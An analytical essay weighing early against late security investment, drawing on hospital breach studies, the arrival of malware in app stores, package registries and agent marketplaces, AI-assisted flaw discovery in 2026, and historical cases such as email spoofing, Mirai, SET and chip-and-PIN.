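Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, studied more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and found that hospitals with more security tools had more breaches. At the start of the period, each additional tool was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach.

Angst and colleagues explain part of this by how hospitals used the tools. In what they call symbolic adoption, a hospital buys a product to satisfy regulators but never builds it into daily work. In substantive adoption, the product becomes part of the routine. Their model sorted hospitals into these two groups. Having more tools was associated with a growing likelihood of breaches over time in the symbolic group. In the substantive group, the likelihood levelled off after about a year but did not fall. They conclude from tests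 with time lags that proactive investment helps only substantive adopters.

However, nobody observed how the hospitals used their tools. The model grouped the hospitals based on the pattern of breaches, and the researchers interpreted one group as symbolic because its members tended to be smaller, older and run for profit. Those hospitals could have had more breaches for other reasons, such as a shortage of skilled staff.

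The two hospital studies also counted breaches differently. For 2005 to 2010, Kwon and Johnson identified 234 hospitals with at least one breach, while Angst and colleagues identified 515. The second team counted every hospital in a group when the parent organisation had a breach, reasoning that most groups keep a shared index of patients. This large difference in the outcome may help explain why the studies disagree.

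Attacks can also lead to security spending, because organisations buy security after an attack and attractive targets buy more of it. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, warn that simple statistical comparisons of security and harm give spurious results for such reasons. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to avoid this problem using a government survey of Israeli firms. At first they too found that firms with more precautions had more incidents.

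The study then considered whether each firm said it had fully implemented a 2017 government security directive. Firms that said they had were probably taking precautions before the incidents in the survey, which happened in 2019 or later. Using this information, the study found that precautions reduced incidents. For the riskiest firms, which were large and used e-commerce and cloud services, adopting six basic measures cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

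That estimate relies on the strong assumption that, after adjusting for the type of firm, roughly one extra precaution explains why firms that had implemented the directive had fewer incidents. These firms used 15.8 precautions on average, compared with 14.7 for the rest, and 42% of them had an incident, compared with 49%. But a firm that follows a directive of more than 140 pages is probably more vigilant in other ways. Gandal and colleagues' method therefore still has the problem of the well-run hospital, which now affects the comparison between firms that implemented the directive and those that didn't.

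*Where is IT in Information Security?* followed 260 listed American firms for eight years and also concluded that security products may not prevent breaches unless people are alert to the threats. These studies suggest that early spending helps if an organisation puts it to use, but the size of the benefit remains very uncertain. They also concern organisations that buy security tools, and none measured the decisions a marketplace operator makes about what thousands of strangers may publish.

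### How soon attackers arrived

The builder of a new ecosystem also needs to estimate how long it has before the first attack. In earlier ecosystems, the first attack came after one to six years.

| Ecosystem | Opened | Early malicious add-on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript packages) | January 2010 | November 2015 or later | Almost 6 years |
| Apple's App Store | July 2008 | July 2012 | 4 years |
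| Android's app store | October 2008 | August 2010 | 22 months |
| Chrome's extension store | December 2010 | March 2012 | 15 months |
| Model Context Protocol | November 2024 | September 2025 | 10 months |
| OpenClaw and ClawHub | About November 2025 | January 2026 | About 2 months |

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) describes 174 malicious packages that attackers had used on npm, PyPI and RubyGems. The oldest was from November 2015. PyPI opened in 2003, so it may have gone twelve years without such an attack. But registries delete malicious packages, and some earlier ones may have left no trace.

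Retail Dive's *A brief history of mobile malware* dates the first Android Trojan, which sent text messages at the phone owner's expense, to August 2010. That Trojan may not have come through Google's store, but attackers were using the store by 2011. That year, the DroidDream campaign published more than 50 malicious apps there, according to Sophos' *Check out this infographic showing the history of mobile threats* (2015).

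Apple and Google made different choices about early security. *Mobile Malware Madness, and How to Cap the Mad Hatters* (Eisenhaur, Gagnon and colleagues, 2011) reports that each company's store had well over 300,000 apps by early 2011. Apple reviewed every app before publication, whereas Google's store was more open. *A Survey of Mobile Malware in the Wild* (2011) counted all known malware that spread on three phone operating systems between January 2009 and June 2011. It found 18 pieces for Android and 4 for the iPhone, and the worst iPhone threats affected only phones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions.

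This comparison is some of the best historical evidence for early review, because the two stores were similar in size and opened within months of each other. But the platforms differed in more than review. Android also let people install apps from outside the store and gave apps more freedom to send text messages, which was how early phone criminals made money.

Nav Jagpal and colleagues at Google reported in 2015 that the company's reactive defence of the Chrome extension store had detected 9,523 malicious extensions over three years, nearly a tenth of all those submitted. Google removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. Fewer than 100 escaped immediate detection, but those reached more than 50 million users. So the number of attacks a marketplace blocks is a poor guide to the harm from the ones it misses.

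Attackers reached agents much sooner, partly because agents gained users faster, and criminals respond to the number of potential victims rather than a store's opening date. The attackers also had less to learn. The first Android criminals had to find a way to make money from a phone, while the ClawHub attackers could rent an infostealer and reuse a trick that had worked elsewhere. Attackers will still be able to reuse existing tools and tricks when the next marketplace opens.

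The table overstates how quickly attackers arrive because it includes only ecosystems that somebody attacked, not those that closed or faded first. For a builder who doesn't know whether the product will become popular, the expected wait before an attack is longer than the table shows.

### The honeymoon effect

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found that the first exploitable flaws in new software usually took a while to appear, although software engineers expect a program to be weakest on the day of release, when nobody has yet found the easy mistakes. The study covered 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems and browsers. In 62% of the releases, the first publicly reported exploitable flaw took longer to appear after release than the second took to appear after the first. The study called the time from release to the first flaw the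 honeymoon, and its median length was 110 days.

The effect is moderate. If people found flaws at a steady random rate, the first interval would be the longer one about 50% of the time, compared with the 62% reported. Many of the 700 releases were versions of the same program and shared flaws, so they are not independent cases. The reported ratios are also not quite consistent. The first interval was typically 1.54 times as long as the second across all releases, which is higher than the figure for either open-source software (1.23) or closed-source software (1.48).

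Clark and colleagues attribute the honeymoon, the period before anyone finds a flaw in a new release, to the time people need to become familiar with a program. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a new release was also present in an earlier version. If they are right, the honeymoon should be shorter in these cases, and it was. When the first flaw was in new code, the honeymoon was nearly twice as long relative to the time between the first and second flaws. The median honeymoon was 110 days, or 83 days when the count included releases that had no honeymoon because they contained a flaw that was already public.

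The honeymoon is a reason to wait, since it gives a builder a few months to see how people use a product. But the study measured when someone reported an exploitable flaw, not when a criminal first used one. Its findings also have little bearing on marketplaces. ClawHub let attackers publish on the site, so they did not need to study its code.

### Has AI ended the honeymoon?

An AI system can read an unfamiliar program in hours, which should shorten any delay that depends on familiarity. No study has yet repeated the 2010 measurement for recent software, but there is indirect evidence. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined a decade of public records of software flaws. The number of flaws disclosed between January and October rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026. Among flaws in code of known age, severe ones at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often as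 in 2025.

In the records, 70% of the credits for finding flaws in 2026 went to people or teams who had never received one before, up from 51% in 2025. Long experience therefore seems to matter less in finding flaws than it did.

The evidence on how soon attacks follow disclosure is less clear. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. Lbath and colleagues found almost no change among flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication. The median delay for these flaws was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026.

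Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each study handles attacks that come long after a flaw is disclosed. The data in *Certifying Ghosts* end on 1 July 2026, so no flaw disclosed after May 2024 could yet show a delay of 771 days. Flaws from 2018 had eight years in which late attacks could occur, which raised their median delay. Lbath and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking every flaw for the same 90 days, but their method could not show whether longer delays had really disappeared. *Certifying Ghosts* also acknowledges that its data do not prove AI was the cause. Mandiant's average time from patch to attack had already fallen from 63 days to 5 by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

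Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives a more direct test of proactive investment. Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these companies with Chinese and Russian firms that could not use the model. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, while still fixing reported flaws as quickly as before.

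After the programme began, the share of the companies' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. The number exploited did not clearly change, and attackers used about 6.5 of each month's newly disclosed flaws within three months both before and after the launch. The percentage fell because the additional flaws the companies disclosed were mostly ones that no attacker was using. This fits the argument that much proactive work guards against attacks that would never have come. But it may be too early to tell, because attackers had probably developed most of the exploits they used in 2026 before the programme began. Mosk's figures rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

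Finding flaws earlier also helps only if somebody fixes them. When AI companies and other finders sent reports in bulk to outside developers, Lbath and colleagues found that the developers fixed only 5% to 26%. They graded 15 kinds of defence and found the strongest evidence for writing software in languages that prevent memory errors. Such errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025. This evidence is for new code. Converting large existing programs is still an unsolved problem, so a builder gets this benefit most easily by choosing the language at the start.

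### Email and connected devices paid later

The 1982 standard for sending email had no way to check the sender, so anyone could write any name in the "From" line. This mattered little while most users were researchers who trusted one another, but spammers and fraudsters later exploited it widely. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in 2012 that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year.

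Engineers published the main ways to verify a sender's domain in 2006 and 2007, about 25 years after the original email standard. Receivers could not reject unverified mail while most legitimate mail was unverified, and senders had little reason to adopt verification until receivers required it. Google and Yahoo began requiring it of bulk senders only in February 2024. Agent marketplaces could face the same difficulty in introducing binding permission lists.

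Email's designers may have been right to leave out strong identity checks in 1982, because a more secure email might have attracted few users. A rival standard, X.400, later offered much more elaborate security, but it was harder to use and lost to the simpler system.

The case against adding security late is clearer for connected devices such as cameras and video recorders. Morabito and Tatipamula describe the security of these devices as largely retrofitted. Manufacturers sold them with fixed passwords and software that owners could not update. In 2016 the Mirai malware tried about 60 common factory passwords on devices across the internet and used the ones it got into to flood websites with traffic. That October it disrupted Twitter, Netflix and many other services. Morabito and Tatipamula write that millions of devices were hijacked, but measurements from the time show a peak closer to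 600,000.

A different password for each device would have stopped the original Mirai attack at little cost, and manufacturers would not have needed to predict what criminals would do with a hijacked camera. They had little reason to pay for it, because the websites suffered the damage and the cameras kept working. Waiting for an attack did not bring a quick correction either, as Britain banned common default passwords on such products only in April 2024, more than seven years after Mirai.

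### Early security that few people used

Visa and Mastercard prepared for online card fraud before most people had bought anything online. In 1997 they published Secure Electronic Transaction (SET), a standard that let a customer pay without showing the card number to the shop:

1. The customer obtained a digital certificate from their bank and installed wallet software on their computer.
2. The software encrypted the order for the shop and the card details for the bank, and signed the two together so that nobody could swap them.
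3. The shop passed the sealed card details to the bank, which approved the payment.

SET's designers correctly identified a threat. In January 2000 a thief published thousands of card numbers stolen from the online music shop CD Universe. Under SET, the shop would not have needed to hold those numbers. But hardly anyone used SET, because customers had to get certificates and shops had to install new software before they had customers who could use it.

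They used Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) instead, which had been in Netscape's browser since 1995. SSL encrypted the card number on its way to the shop but did not protect it afterwards. It required much less of its users than SET did, since only the shop needed a certificate and the customer had nothing to install. SSL was also an early investment, made before online card fraud was common, so timing does not explain why it succeeded and SET failed.

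IPsec, which encrypts and authenticates traffic between computers, had a similar history. When engineers designed IPv6, the successor to the internet's main addressing protocol, in the 1990s, they required every full implementation to include IPsec, but they could not make anyone turn it on. Two computers first had to agree on keys and verify each other's identity, and most applications already had their own encryption. In 2011 the internet's standards body reduced the requirement to a recommendation. Many companies use IPsec to connect their offices, but most of that use did not depend on the IPv6 rule.

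These cases support the finding of Angst and colleagues that buying or installing a defence is different from using it. Builders should not count a security feature as a benefit as soon as it exists. OpenClaw's optional sandbox, for example, protects only the people who turn it on.

### Fraud moved to whatever was left

British banks had years of fraud records when they replaced signatures with chips and PINs between 2004 and 2006, and they predicted some of the results correctly. As Böhme and Moore describe, fraud in shops declined, and so did losses from lost and stolen cards used within Britain. But criminals began copying British cards and using them at foreign cash machines that did not check the chip. They also used stolen card numbers to buy things online or by telephone, which required no PIN.

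The banks had expected some growth in these remote purchases but underestimated it. According to their trade body, losses of this kind rose from about £150 million in 2004 to about £330 million in 2008. Online shopping also grew in these years, so fraudsters had more opportunities as well as a new motive. Many banks responded by giving customers small card readers that could check a PIN at home.

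This case supports both sides of the timing debate. The new cards stopped the fraud they were designed to stop, and the banks could tell that signatures were weak without waiting for a new kind of attack. But even with good data, they could not predict how quickly criminals would change their methods, and they had to keep money and staff available for the next weakness. Some criminals on ClawHub likewise changed their methods after it added scanners.

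### The danger of choosing the examples

A writer could make either strategy look foolish by choosing two of these cases:

| | Turned out well | Turned out badly |
|---|---|---|
| Early security | SSL, Apple's app reviews | SET, the IPsec requirement |
| Late security | npm in its first years | Email, connected devices |

People also remember some outcomes better than others. A disaster such as Mirai becomes a standard example, while an early defence that worked may be forgotten because it prevented the attack. Products that ignored security and failed for other reasons are forgotten too. The table includes npm only because it became important enough for researchers to study.

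How successful an approach to security looks also depends on when someone judges it. In 2015, npm seemed to show that a registry could operate for years with little vetting. Since then, attackers have used it to distribute the poisoned versions of Nx and the postmark-mcp server, which copied emails. SSL would have looked less successful in 1995, when its first public version had serious flaws, than it did a few years later.

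A fairer comparison would include every ecosystem that opened in a given period, whether or not anyone attacked it, and record its defences, its growth and the harm to its users. The hospital studies come closer to this because they included thousands of hospitals that never reported a breach. For agent marketplaces, researchers would have to start collecting data before the unsuccessful ones disappear.
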